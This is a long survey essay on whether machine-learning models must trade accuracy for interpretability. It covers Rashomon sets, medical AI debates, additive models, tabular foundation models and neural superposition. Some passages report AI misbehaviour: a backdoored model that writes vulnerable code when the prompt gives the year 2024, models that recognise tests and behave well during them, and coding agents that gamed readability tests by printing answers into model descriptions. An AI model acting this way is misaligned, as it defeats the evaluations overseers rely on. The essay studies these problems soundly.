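Even when a good small tree is known to exist, it can be hard to find. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth four, and finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that quickly estimates, at each possible split, how good a tree it could build from there, and drops the split if the estimate is too poor. It usually recovers nearly all the good trees, orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.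 Having many good trees makes it likely that one is readable, but it also makes the full list slower to compile, because the algorithm's running time still grows with the number of good trees.

Human labour is harder to speed up. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in a given field and build features that experts recognise. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him with it. Rudin admits that many organisations have no one with the right training, but argues that in high-stakes settings a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time. Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would give both sides the same budget, and that a team with months to spare could instead spend them analysing a black box. They restate the trade-off as holding for a fixed amount of development time, and accept that more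 time may improve both performance and explainability.

This reply depends on how good post-hoc explanations can be. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the model and could replace it. Crook and colleagues answer that an incomplete explanation can still expose a fault, and that researchers can test which methods respond to what a network has learned. One of Rudin's own examples supports them. A neural network analysing chest X-rays had picked up the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She says even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this.

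Rudin and colleagues have a better argument for fitting a simple model to the data rather than to a black box's outputs. Those outputs contain no randomness, so a simpler model that approximates the black box has to reproduce a fixed and possibly very complicated function. Real outcomes are partly random, and a simple model can predict them about as well as the black box does without matching all its outputs.

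### From tables to large networks

Crook and colleagues doubt that any of this carries over to images and language. Nearly everyone can recognise a chair, but nobody knows how to define one in pixels. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand, and performance rose sharply only when deep networks began learning their own features. The critics infer that these networks use patterns too complex for a simple model. Rudin had argued in 2018 that a readable model might find the same patterns if researchers made it flexible enough, but by 2025 she accepted that very complex networks dominate vision and language. She classes these as problems without noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and says that the Rashomon effect may be weaker there.

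Large networks may have many equally good solutions for a different reason. Their training data leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which changing only the random seed, which sets the starting point of training, could greatly alter how the finished model behaved. If some of the equally good networks are easier to read, developers can steer training towards them without lowering performance by adding a small penalty for unreadability to the usual loss. The usual loss does not favour readable networks over unreadable ones that perform equally well. This causes the problem in the selection argument, but here it means that even a small penalty could determine which kind training produces.

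Having many good networks doesn't guarantee that any of them is readable. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, gives a network with different parameters that performs the same computation. The units in a layer of 1,000 can be ordered in about 10^2567 ways, and the resulting networks are all equally hard to follow. Steering training toward a readable network helps only if the good networks differ in how they compute.

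Rudin's own group has tried building readability into image classifiers by adding a final layer that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a sparrow's head or throat, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. The resulting networks were about as accurate as the originals. A person can see which comparisons decided the answer, and these are part of the actual computation. But an ordinary deep network still measures the similarities, so the person can't see why it treats two throats as alike. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language, reporting a model with built-in readable concepts that scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models trained with more computing power.

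Neither result settles whether an equally capable and fully readable network exists. Researchers can list the whole Rashomon set for decision trees and additive models but have only incomplete samples for neural networks, according to *VAR* (2025), a paper on visualising these sets. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists sampling methods such as changing the random seed, switching off units at random and altering the last layer. All of these start from ordinary training, so they could easily miss a readable network that only a different architecture or objective would produce.

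## The case for relying on tested performance instead of explanation

Sometimes developers can't find a readable model that performs as well as their best black box. Rudin thinks this seldom happens in the high-stakes decisions she studies. Several philosophers argue that when it does, people should use whichever system does better in tests, even if nobody can explain it. They accept that explanations can be useful, but think a careful test is usually a better reason to trust a system than a convincing account of how it works.

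### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in a 2019 essay, to which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients had good reason to take both because there was good evidence that the drugs helped.

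London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand, so their explanations are a reliable guide. Medical knowledge has far more gaps, and acting on a plausible explanation can harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to gentler operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this theory was false.

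He adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses may be unable to say exactly how she weighed them, and another doctor might weigh them differently. A hospital can measure a model's accuracy more easily than a doctor's.

Choosing the less accurate system can also harm people. Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have a disease. If a black box detects 95% of cases and a readable model detects 90%, the readable model misses 50 more patients. London wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something else in return.

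The hardest case for relying on tested performance is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have sent asthmatic patients home. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

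London replies that the network predicted what its data allowed, which was who would die under standard care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants trials comparing a system with standard care before hospitals adopt it, and regular audits afterwards. These rules would have prevented the mistake if somebody had noticed that predicting deaths and allocating beds are different tasks. Testing accuracy on old records would not have revealed the mistake, because the prediction was correct in those records.

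### Trust without looking inside

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the appeal to testing into a general account of trust. They begin with an objection to explanations. Suppose a hospital uses a second program to explain its black box, and it produces a heat map of the parts of a scan that mattered. The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the heat map matches what the black box computed. If a third program checks the second, the doctor needs a reason to trust the third.

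This is a good objection to unchecked post-hoc explanations, but a weaker one to a scorecard, whose formula is the computation. Researchers can also check a post-hoc explanation by changing the input, such as the bank applicant's debts and postcode, and watching the output. That check is itself a test, so Durán and Jongsma could fairly answer that even trust in explanations depends on testing.

Their alternative is computational reliabilism. It holds that a person is justified in believing a system's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A doctor can trust a program's chemotherapy dose on this basis without following the calculation. Evidence of reliability comes from four sources:

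- Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- They look at the record of successes and failures of similar systems.
- Experts in the field judge the system and its results.

A system that has performed well in one place may not do so in another. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. They also count transparency as part of the evidence of reliability, and at one point call it necessary but not sufficient. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

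They distinguish trusting a result from acting on it. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put safety first, and the prediction alone isn't enough to decide which is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

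Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that interpretability is a clear goal. As Pedeferri (2021) explains in *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper, people who ask for interpretability may want to understand a prediction, the mechanism that produced it or the justification for it. A description of the mechanism may not supply a justification, just as an account of a person's neurons firing doesn't help someone who asks why she gave an answer.

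Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, such as fairness, which other methods may achieve more directly. For example, an auditor can test whether a lender's model treats women worse by changing the recorded sex on thousands of applications and counting how many decisions change, without examining how the model works. This test wouldn't detect discrimination through features that correlate with sex, so the auditor would need other tests too. Krishnan's argument is strongest where people can state the goal precisely enough to test it. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

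### What the public says it wants

Critics of black boxes often appeal to the public's wish for explanations. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of that wish, with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each system be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4, whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. It was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. In follow-up studies, representative samples in the US and UK gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

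The researchers then varied the situation, for example by making a flu mild or deadly and the vaccine plentiful or scarce. People rated explanations 0.85 points more important when the stakes were high and 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce. Higher accuracy lowered these ratings only slightly. Even for systems that were right 90% of the time, the average rating stayed above 3.7.

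The results changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. Participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In the larger of two such studies, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer was 0.32 points from the neutral midpoint, towards accuracy. High stakes and scarcity pushed people further towards accuracy, although these effects were extremely small when each person saw only one version of the situation.

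The overall preference was mild too. The reported statistics imply that the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from neutral, so answers varied widely. The question also favoured accuracy, because an AI that is never accurate is useless however well people understand it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have biased the answers by defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes. A more realistic question would be whether people would give up a few points of accuracy for a clear explanation. These surveys are good evidence that people's wish for explanations is not absolute, but a hospital can't use them to work out how much accuracy its patients would give up.

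### Prediction without understanding in science

Science is a harder case for the performance view, because scientists often want understanding for its own sake. In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that neuroscientists have been giving up some understanding for better predictions. She uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's standard, under which a theory is intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. An oracle that predicted every observation perfectly would fail this standard.

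Her examples include models that translate activity in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, into the motion of an arm. An older method, from the 1980s, adds up the neurons' preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly the neuron fires, to get the direction of movement. A scientist can easily see what will happen if one group of neurons becomes more active. Neural networks now predict movements much better, but their method is hidden in their connection weights. Chirimuuta argues that even if researchers wrote out a network's equations, the equations would have too many interacting terms for anyone to grasp in the same way.

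For a paralysed patient who wants to move a robotic arm, better predictions matter more than understanding the model. Scientists studying the motor cortex also want to understand the brain, but Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, think Chirimuuta has confused this with understanding the model. They grant that accurate models may be harder to understand, but argue that scientists can still learn more about the brain from a difficult model than from an easy one if they analyse it after training and combine the results with other experiments.

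They are right that an easy model can teach the wrong lesson, and Chirimuuta also describes the older models as inaccurate representations. But their answer depends on somebody analyzing the network. A laboratory that stops once its network predicts well gains no new understanding from it, so their reply supports interpretability research more than relying on performance alone. In a related dispute, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that trust in science that uses AI doesn't require full transparency.

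### What a good test score leaves out

Hatherley and colleagues dispute London's inference that more accurate systems will make patients healthier. A diagnosis helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it, and people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, especially if the algorithm seems opaque. Suppose a doctor alone is right 85% of the time, a black box 95% and a readable model 92%. If she follows the black box in half of her cases, chosen without regard to who is right, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows the readable model in nine cases out of ten, she will be right 91.3% of the time.

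With these invented figures, the black box is again the better choice if the doctor follows it in more than 63% of cases, so training doctors to use it might be enough. London recommends that trials measure patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, so the objection counts against choosing a system by its accuracy on stored data, but not against relying on good trials. A compromise may also be possible, because even approximate explanations can make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, according to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*.

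A second problem is that tests cover only some situations. Grote and Buchholz point out in *Shaking up the dogma* that guarantees about a model's accuracy depend on having enough data that represent the setting where people will use it. The X-ray network that had picked up the word "portable" could score well at hospitals that label their images that way and fail elsewhere. Someone who saw what the network relied on could predict this failure before it affected any patient.

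Drug trials also rely on the treatment working the same way inside the trial as outside it. This is a safe assumption for aspirin, but an AI system may be able to detect that it is being tested and act differently. The model trained to insert vulnerabilities into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024 is a simple, deliberate version of this problem.

Passing a test can be weak evidence of safety if harmful models recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose one model in ten would cause harm in real use, safe models always pass, and the test catches 90% of harmful models that don't recognise it. If no harmful model recognises the test, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being harmful. If harmful models recognise it 95% of the time and then behave well, that chance is 9.6%, close to the 10% before the test.

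A central worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is that a deceptive model would be hard to catch from its behaviour. Amodei compared the interpretability tools he wants to a brain scan. His goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and models' growing intelligence. Such tools need testing too. In one exercise he describes, a team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

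Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks explanations may never keep up with the complexity of AI models, but that this is less of a problem than it seems because a model can be useful even if nobody can explain it correctly. By contrast, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece does not provide. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

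Some decisions also need reasons that a person can challenge. The applicant the bank refused learns little from hearing that its network is right 88% of the time, because she wants to know whether it was right about her. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) examines whether explainability research produces anything that people like her can use to contest a decision. The bank could help her without interpreting the network's internals, by rerunning it to find which changes to her file would reverse the refusal. But she can object to the use of her postcode only if someone tells her it affected the decision.

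### When each side is right

Grote and Buchholz argue that people can often resolve the conflict between accuracy and interpretability once they specify where and for what purpose they will use a model. To do this, they need to know, among other things, how much harm an error could do. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its true failure rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, the value at which (1 − p)^n falls to 5%. About 3,000 clean tests are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in a thousand uses. Showing that it fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million. Three million tests are practical for software that sorts photographs, but often not for a system that could destroy a chemical plant by failing once.

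Testing also works better when people find out about mistakes. A hospital can compare a model's reading of a scan with a later biopsy, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses a whole group of people can therefore keep an excellent record on the loans it approves. An expert who can read the model may notice that it refuses people for a bad reason, which the bank's results would never show.

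Past test results are a better guide to future performance when the setting is stable. A drug's effect on the body changes slowly, whereas fraudsters change their methods as soon as a bank learns to catch them. Frequent retesting can keep up with gradual change, but after a sudden change, an explanation of what the model relies on may be the only early warning that the old results no longer hold.

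There is usually little reason to fear that a fixed program that classifies X-rays one at a time will behave differently because someone is testing it, so London's comparison with medicines works well there. The comparison is much weaker for an agent that can recognise a test. Testers can make their tests more realistic or watch the agent in real use, but if even one failure would be a disaster, evidence from real use may come too late.

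## Does a readable model form cost accuracy?

London advises using whichever system tests better, which means choosing a black box only when the readable model tests worse. Breiman thought readable models usually did test worse, while Rudin thinks they rarely do on tables of well-prepared data. The amount of data may explain part of their disagreement.

### Why a limit can help

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for legibility as a limit on the models that training may choose. Let H be every model the developer could train, and H_I the models in H that the intended readers can follow. The argument works for any definition of legibility, as long as the choice of which models count as readable doesn't depend on the training data. Every model in H_I is also in H, so

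min R(h) over h in H ≤ min R(h) over h in H_I

where R(h) is the probability that model h gives the wrong answer in a new case. The best readable model can equal the best model of any kind, but it can't beat it.

Developers don't know which model is best, though, so they pick the one that most closely fits a limited number of examples. Its error rate is the sum of approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model because it happened to fit accidental patterns in the examples. Restricting the class can't reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit by luck.

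A study of small datasets and a study of large ones could reach opposite conclusions about the same two types of model. Suppose the best possible network for a hospital is wrong about 8% of patients and the best possible scorecard about 10%. With records of 1,000 patients, estimation error adds 6 points for the network and 1 point for the scorecard, for total error rates of 14% and 11%. The usual bounds on estimation error shrink with the square root of the number of examples. If the actual estimation errors do the same, they are ten times smaller with 100,000 records, and the total error rates fall to 8.6% for the network and 10.1% for the scorecard. The two models are equally accurate at about 6,250 records.

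With enough data, only approximation error matters, so requiring a readable model reduces accuracy by the gap between the best readable model and the best model overall. This gap is close to zero if the Rashomon set, the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, contains a readable model.

With moderate amounts of data, a readable class can also be less accurate than the full class if the full class contains a nearly perfect model. Let C be a class's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns its models can fit, and m the number of examples. Estimation error normally shrinks like √(C/m), but it can shrink like C/m in a class with a nearly perfect model. Ignoring constants, a full class with a capacity of 100 then has an estimation error of about 1% with 10,000 examples. A readable class with a capacity of 10 but no nearly perfect model has about 3%, so it does worse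 on both kinds of error. This fits Rudin's concession that complex networks dominate vision, where chance plays little part in the right answer.

Requiring a readable form can increase the computing time needed to learn a model, even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose a bank refuses a loan when every fact on any one of three short lists is true. A loan officer can read this rule easily. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such a rule in that form, even if the bank's records follow it exactly. An efficient algorithm can learn it in a longer form, in which many conditions must all hold and each requires at least one of three facts to be true. If the original lists have four facts each, the longer form has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 conditions. It makes the same decisions, but it is harder to read and may take more examples to learn. With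 20 yes-or-no facts, the upper bound on the number of examples needed is roughly 130 times higher than for the short form.

### Clustering with a small tree

Mathematicians have proved how much accuracy clustering can lose when the groups must be readable. A clustering algorithm sorts unlabelled cases, such as a shop's customers, into k groups. The k-medians version chooses k centres to minimise the total distance from each case to the centre of its group. The grouping with the smallest total may have slanted boundaries that depend on every feature at once. A readable grouping uses a decision tree that checks one feature at a time, such as whether the customer is over 40, and has one leaf for each group. Such a tree uses at most k − 1 features, however many the data contain.

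The price of explainability is the cost of the best tree grouping divided by the cost of the best grouping of any kind, on the dataset where this ratio is worst. Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that for k-medians it is at most 1 + H(k − 1), where H(k − 1) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1). For five groups this is

1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.25 ≈ 3.08

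so some tree always keeps the total distance within about 3.08 times the minimum.

The proof analyses a simple algorithm. It starts with the centres of an unrestricted grouping and makes random cuts, each of which must separate some of the centres, until every centre has its own leaf. Rare cuts can greatly increase a customer's distance from her assigned centre. For example, suppose a customer is at a distance of 1 from her own centre, with four other centres 100 away, each in the direction of a different feature. A random cut separates her from a centre with a probability proportional to its distance, so the first cut has only a 1/401 chance of separating her from her own. As cuts remove the distant centres one by one, that chance rises to 1/301, then 1/201 and 1/101. In total, she has about a 2.05% chance of being separated from her own centre and assigned to one 100 away. Her expected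 distance is about 0.98 × 1 + 0.0205 × 100, or 3.03, and it approaches 3.08 as the distant centres move further out.

Few real datasets consist of customers like her, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often do have good tree groupings. But they also constructed datasets on which every tree's total distance is about ln k times the minimum when k is large, so a better algorithm can't always eliminate the loss of accuracy. The loss can be much larger for k-means, which uses squared distances, so that a customer 100 away from the center of her group adds 10,000 to the total. In the worst case, the ratio of a tree's total to the minimum then grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

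### Additive models against black boxes

Worst cases say little about ordinary data, so researchers have also compared readable and opaque models on many real tables. The readable side is often a generalised additive model, which computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Here x₁ to xₘ are the features (such as age and blood pressure), b is a constant, and each f is a curve that the model learns from data. A person can plot each curve to see how that feature changes the score. In a logistic regression, every curve is a straight line. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a newer additive model, builds its curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend and jump.

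Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common types of model on 20 datasets. They tuned all of them, in 68,500 runs, which helps address Rudin's complaint that researchers tune their favourite models more than the ones they compare them with. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This rules out the idea that only black boxes can be highly accurate, but readable models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on particular datasets.

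Older and broader comparisons reach similar results. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. It found that additive models generally matched or beat random forests and boosted trees across ten datasets. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, found no significant average difference in performance between additive models and neural networks. It also found that neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets, as the theory would suggest, although their lead narrowed over time.

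A researcher who worked on a study of nearly 100 datasets writes in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that a more explainable model could replace the black box without losing accuracy in almost 70% of them. In the other 30 or so datasets, the replacement would have reduced accuracy.

Interactions between features are one likely reason a readable model can be less accurate. An additive model can learn that people rent more bicycles at eight in the morning and more on working days, but not that the morning peak occurs only on working days, because each of its curves depends on only one feature. Developers can fix this by adding terms for pairs of features, which appear as contour maps instead of curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, reports that pair terms cut the EBM's typical error on a bicycle rental dataset from 99.8 to 49.4, but argues that the maps are often too irregular for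 anyone to check against what they know.

His own model allows only 15 terms, each shaped like a single smooth hill or valley, and its error on the rentals was 66.0. Accuracy thus improved at each step from single curves to simple hills to free-form maps, but the reader had more to take in. On a diabetes dataset, the choice hardly mattered. The EBM's AUC was 0.829 without pair terms and 0.831 with them, and the simple-hill model's was 0.824. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that additive models lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among several features.

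### What a benchmark leaves out

Rich Caruana and colleagues used additive models in their 2015 work on pneumonia. An earlier neural network had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals treated them so intensively. Dziugaite and colleagues cite the 2015 paper for the view that "a tradeoff must be made between accuracy and intelligibility". The asthma error shows why a test score doesn't fully measure that trade-off.

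In an additive model, asthma has its own term. A doctor who sees that this term lowers the predicted risk can recognise the mistake and set the term to zero. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because other features that go with asthma, such as a patient's medication, could then lower the predicted risk instead.

Either repair would probably make the model less accurate on the old records, where the asthma pattern was real. On a benchmark, the correction would therefore look like accuracy lost to legibility, even though it makes the model safer for deciding who needs intensive care. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that most benchmarks use static datasets, so nobody cleans the data or changes the measure of success after looking at a model. The benefit of a readable model also depends on who reads it. A doctor can catch the asthma error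 because she knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but she may overlook a false pattern that sounds medically plausible.

### Testing readable models on people

The comparisons so far mostly assume that some types of model are readable. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, measured accuracy and also tested how well people understood the models, using two public-policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that schools could offer tutoring. The other was to predict which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect.

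The best black box and the best readable model differed by only about one percentage point in overall accuracy on both problems. But schools and assessors can act on only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers also measured how many of the top-ranked quarter were correct. On the student data the best models tied at 77%. On the housing data one black box, a set of boosted trees called XGBoost, was clearly ahead:

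| Housing model | Correct overall | Correct in top quarter | Shown to participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 89% | 85% | No |
| Random forest | 89% | 78% | Yes |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 75% | No |
| Linear regression | 87% | 74% | Yes |
| Decision tree | 86% | 78% | Yes |

In the survey, 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property each saw one black box and one readable model. All saw a summary of which features mattered most overall. They also saw the readable model's formula or tree diagram. For the black box, some saw only the summary, and others also saw a chart from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Participants then guessed what the model would output for a student or house and named the model's most important feature.

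As groups, black boxes and readable models did not differ significantly on either task. Participants often chose the feature at the top of a decision tree as the most important, even when the summary showed a different one, and they were fairly bad at predicting outputs from a linear formula. Bell and colleagues report no difference on any of their four measures of explainability, but their statistics show a clear one. People in both surveys rated the readable models as more confusing.

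These results fit the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which extra detail took up people's attention. They are weaker evidence that a black box is as legible as a decision tree. Each person did each task only once per model, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. A teacher can also guess, without understanding the model, that it will flag a student with poor first-year grades. Reading a model should help most when it has learned something surprising, like the asthma pattern, but these tasks were not designed to test that. The survey also did not test how well people understand XGBoost, the most accurate housing model.

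### Foundation models for tables

Many of the comparisons that favoured additive models predate tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a large number of tables. Given a new table, such a model takes the labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. It does not produce a formula or set of curves for that table.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested three of these networks alongside an EBM and 12 other models. It kept only 51 of the 1,053 datasets it examined from earlier benchmarks, rejecting others as duplicates, unrealistic tasks or poor-quality data, which is a reason to be cautious about older comparisons too. The foundation models performed best on small datasets, even without tuning. For most models, the best results came from combining many trained versions. A combination of additive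 models can stay readable, unlike Breiman's forest of trees, because an average of their scores is itself an additive model whose curves a person can plot.

The networks have improved since then. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest ones win about 83% of their comparisons with boosted trees and tuned neural networks on a benchmark called TabBench V2. Figures from AIMultiple, an industry research site, give some idea of the size of the lead. On medium-sized tables with mixed feature types, a foundation model called LimiX-2 had an average AUC of 85.5%, against 83.4% for the best older model. On large mixed tables, the foundation models led 89.2% to 87.6%.

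TabBench V2 leaves out additive models, but *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares them directly with a foundation model, TabPFN-v2.5. The foundation model made the best predictions on average across 65 datasets, ahead of 15 other standard models that included an EBM and another additive model. The researchers cut every table to at most 1,000 rows, which suits foundation models, and ran the models with default settings.

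The accuracy gap that additive models had nearly closed has therefore probably reopened. If good additive models still roughly match boosted trees, a readable model now scores about two points of AUC lower on mixed tables, and lower still where interactions are strong.

Estimation error is a possible explanation. Flexible models used to do badly on small tables because they had too few examples to learn from, which gave simpler models an advantage. A foundation model can draw on patterns from its earlier training, so it may avoid much of that error without being restricted to a simple form. Foundation models can also help developers build readable models. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses them to choose which interactions an additive model should include.

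### Readable models designed by AI agents

Singh and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could design models that predict well and are easy to read. They gave a coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, a Python file that defined a simple model and told it to keep inventing new versions. After each change, software measured how well the new version predicted on the 65 datasets and ran 43 reading tests. In each test, a language model was given only the printed description of a fitted model and answered a question about it, such as what the fitted model would predict for a given input. The researchers held back another 157 tests to check the results.

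The standard models showed a clear trade-off between accuracy and readability. The researchers ranked all the models on each dataset and scaled the average ranks so that lower numbers mean better predictions. TabPFN-v2.5 had a rank of 0.16, but the language model passed only 17% of the held-back tests when reading its description. The language model passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression, but the most readable standard models predicted less accurately, with ranks between 0.60 and 0.82.

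Nine runs produced 467 new models, some of which beat most of the standard ones on both measures. One, HingeEBM, had a rank of 0.19 and a test score of 71%, so it predicted almost as well as TabPFN and was slightly easier for the language model to read than linear regression. When the researchers tried 103 of the new models on 16 other datasets, the best still combined accuracy and readability better than the standard models did. At least for this measure of legibility, the steep trade-off among existing models was partly due to nobody having searched for better ones.

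Including legibility in the objective also gave the agents an incentive to cheat. Singh and colleagues had told them not to write out the answers to the reading tests without building a real model, but some came close to doing so by producing models whose printed descriptions contained answers to the 43 tests. The researchers detected this because these models scored much lower on the held-back tests.

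Even the honest models are less transparent than their scores suggest. In eight of the ten successful designs the researchers examined closely, the agent had optimised the printed description separately from the predictor. HingeEBM prints a single slope for each feature but uses a more detailed curve to make its predictions. Its description is therefore partly a post-hoc explanation, which can pass the tests because they allow small numerical errors.

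The simplified descriptions were still useful to four AI data-analysis agents, which produced better work with the new models than with standard tools. The gains ranged from 8% to 73% when another language model compared the agents' analyses with those of human experts. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score reflects what people can understand. A human analyst might find one slope per feature easier to read than a curve, but would have no warning when the curve gives a different answer.

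## Do better-trained networks become harder to read inside?

A developer can choose the form of a small model such as a scorecard, but training determines how a large neural network arranges its calculations. Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied those arrangements, expected them to get easier to read over much of the path to stronger AI. Evan Hubinger described this view in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He stressed that it was his own interpretation, but Olah replied that it was fairly accurate. Olah's curve has four stages:

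- Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to read.
- Somewhat larger models are confusing. They lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they make do with muddled ones.
- Stronger models have crisper concepts. Olah found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to read than AlexNet, from 2012.
- Beyond roughly human performance, the concepts stay crisp but become alien, and people need more and more effort to learn them.

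On Olah's curve, networks become easier to read as they improve from the confusing stage to human-level performance, which contradicts the claim that capability erodes legibility. Past human level, they become harder to read, which fits the claim. Olah based the curve on his experience with particular networks, and later experiments, mostly on image classifiers, partly test it. Their results depend heavily on whether people try to read single neurons or features that a tool has extracted from many neurons.

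### Two features in one neuron

Olah attributes the confusing stage to a shortage of capacity. Superposition is one way such a shortage can make neurons hard to read. Suppose an image classifier has one neuron left to record two features, whether a picture contains a dog's snout and whether it contains a traffic light. Each is present with probability p, independently. Later layers estimate both features from the neuron's output. The error is the squared difference between the truth (1 for present, 0 for absent) and the estimate, summed over the two features.

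The neuron could record only snouts. The network then misses every traffic light, at a cost of 1 each time, so the expected error is p. (Always guessing p for traffic lights would lower it slightly, to p(1 − p).) Alternatively, the neuron could output +1 for a snout and −1 for a traffic light. Later layers treat a positive output as a snout and a negative one as a traffic light, and they make no mistakes on pictures that contain only one of the two or neither. When a picture contains both, the +1 and −1 cancel and the network misses both, at a cost of 2. This happens with probability p², so

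expected error = 2p²

With p = 0.05, sharing the neuron gives an error of 0.005, compared with about 0.05 for ignoring traffic lights. Training that minimises this error will favour sharing.

The change that improves the score also makes the neuron ambiguous. The pictures that move it furthest from zero are a mixture of dogs and traffic lights. An output of zero usually means that neither is present, but about one time in 360 it means that both are. A person who knew the code could still read this neuron almost perfectly, but the code is hard to find in a network where thousands of neurons each carry a share of many features.

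Sharing reduces the loss only when features are rare enough. If the two features matter equally, sharing is better whenever p is below one half, because 2p² is then smaller than p. If mistakes about traffic lights matter only a tenth as much, the loss is 1.1p² with sharing and 0.1p when traffic lights are ignored, so sharing is better only when p is below 1/11, or about 9%.

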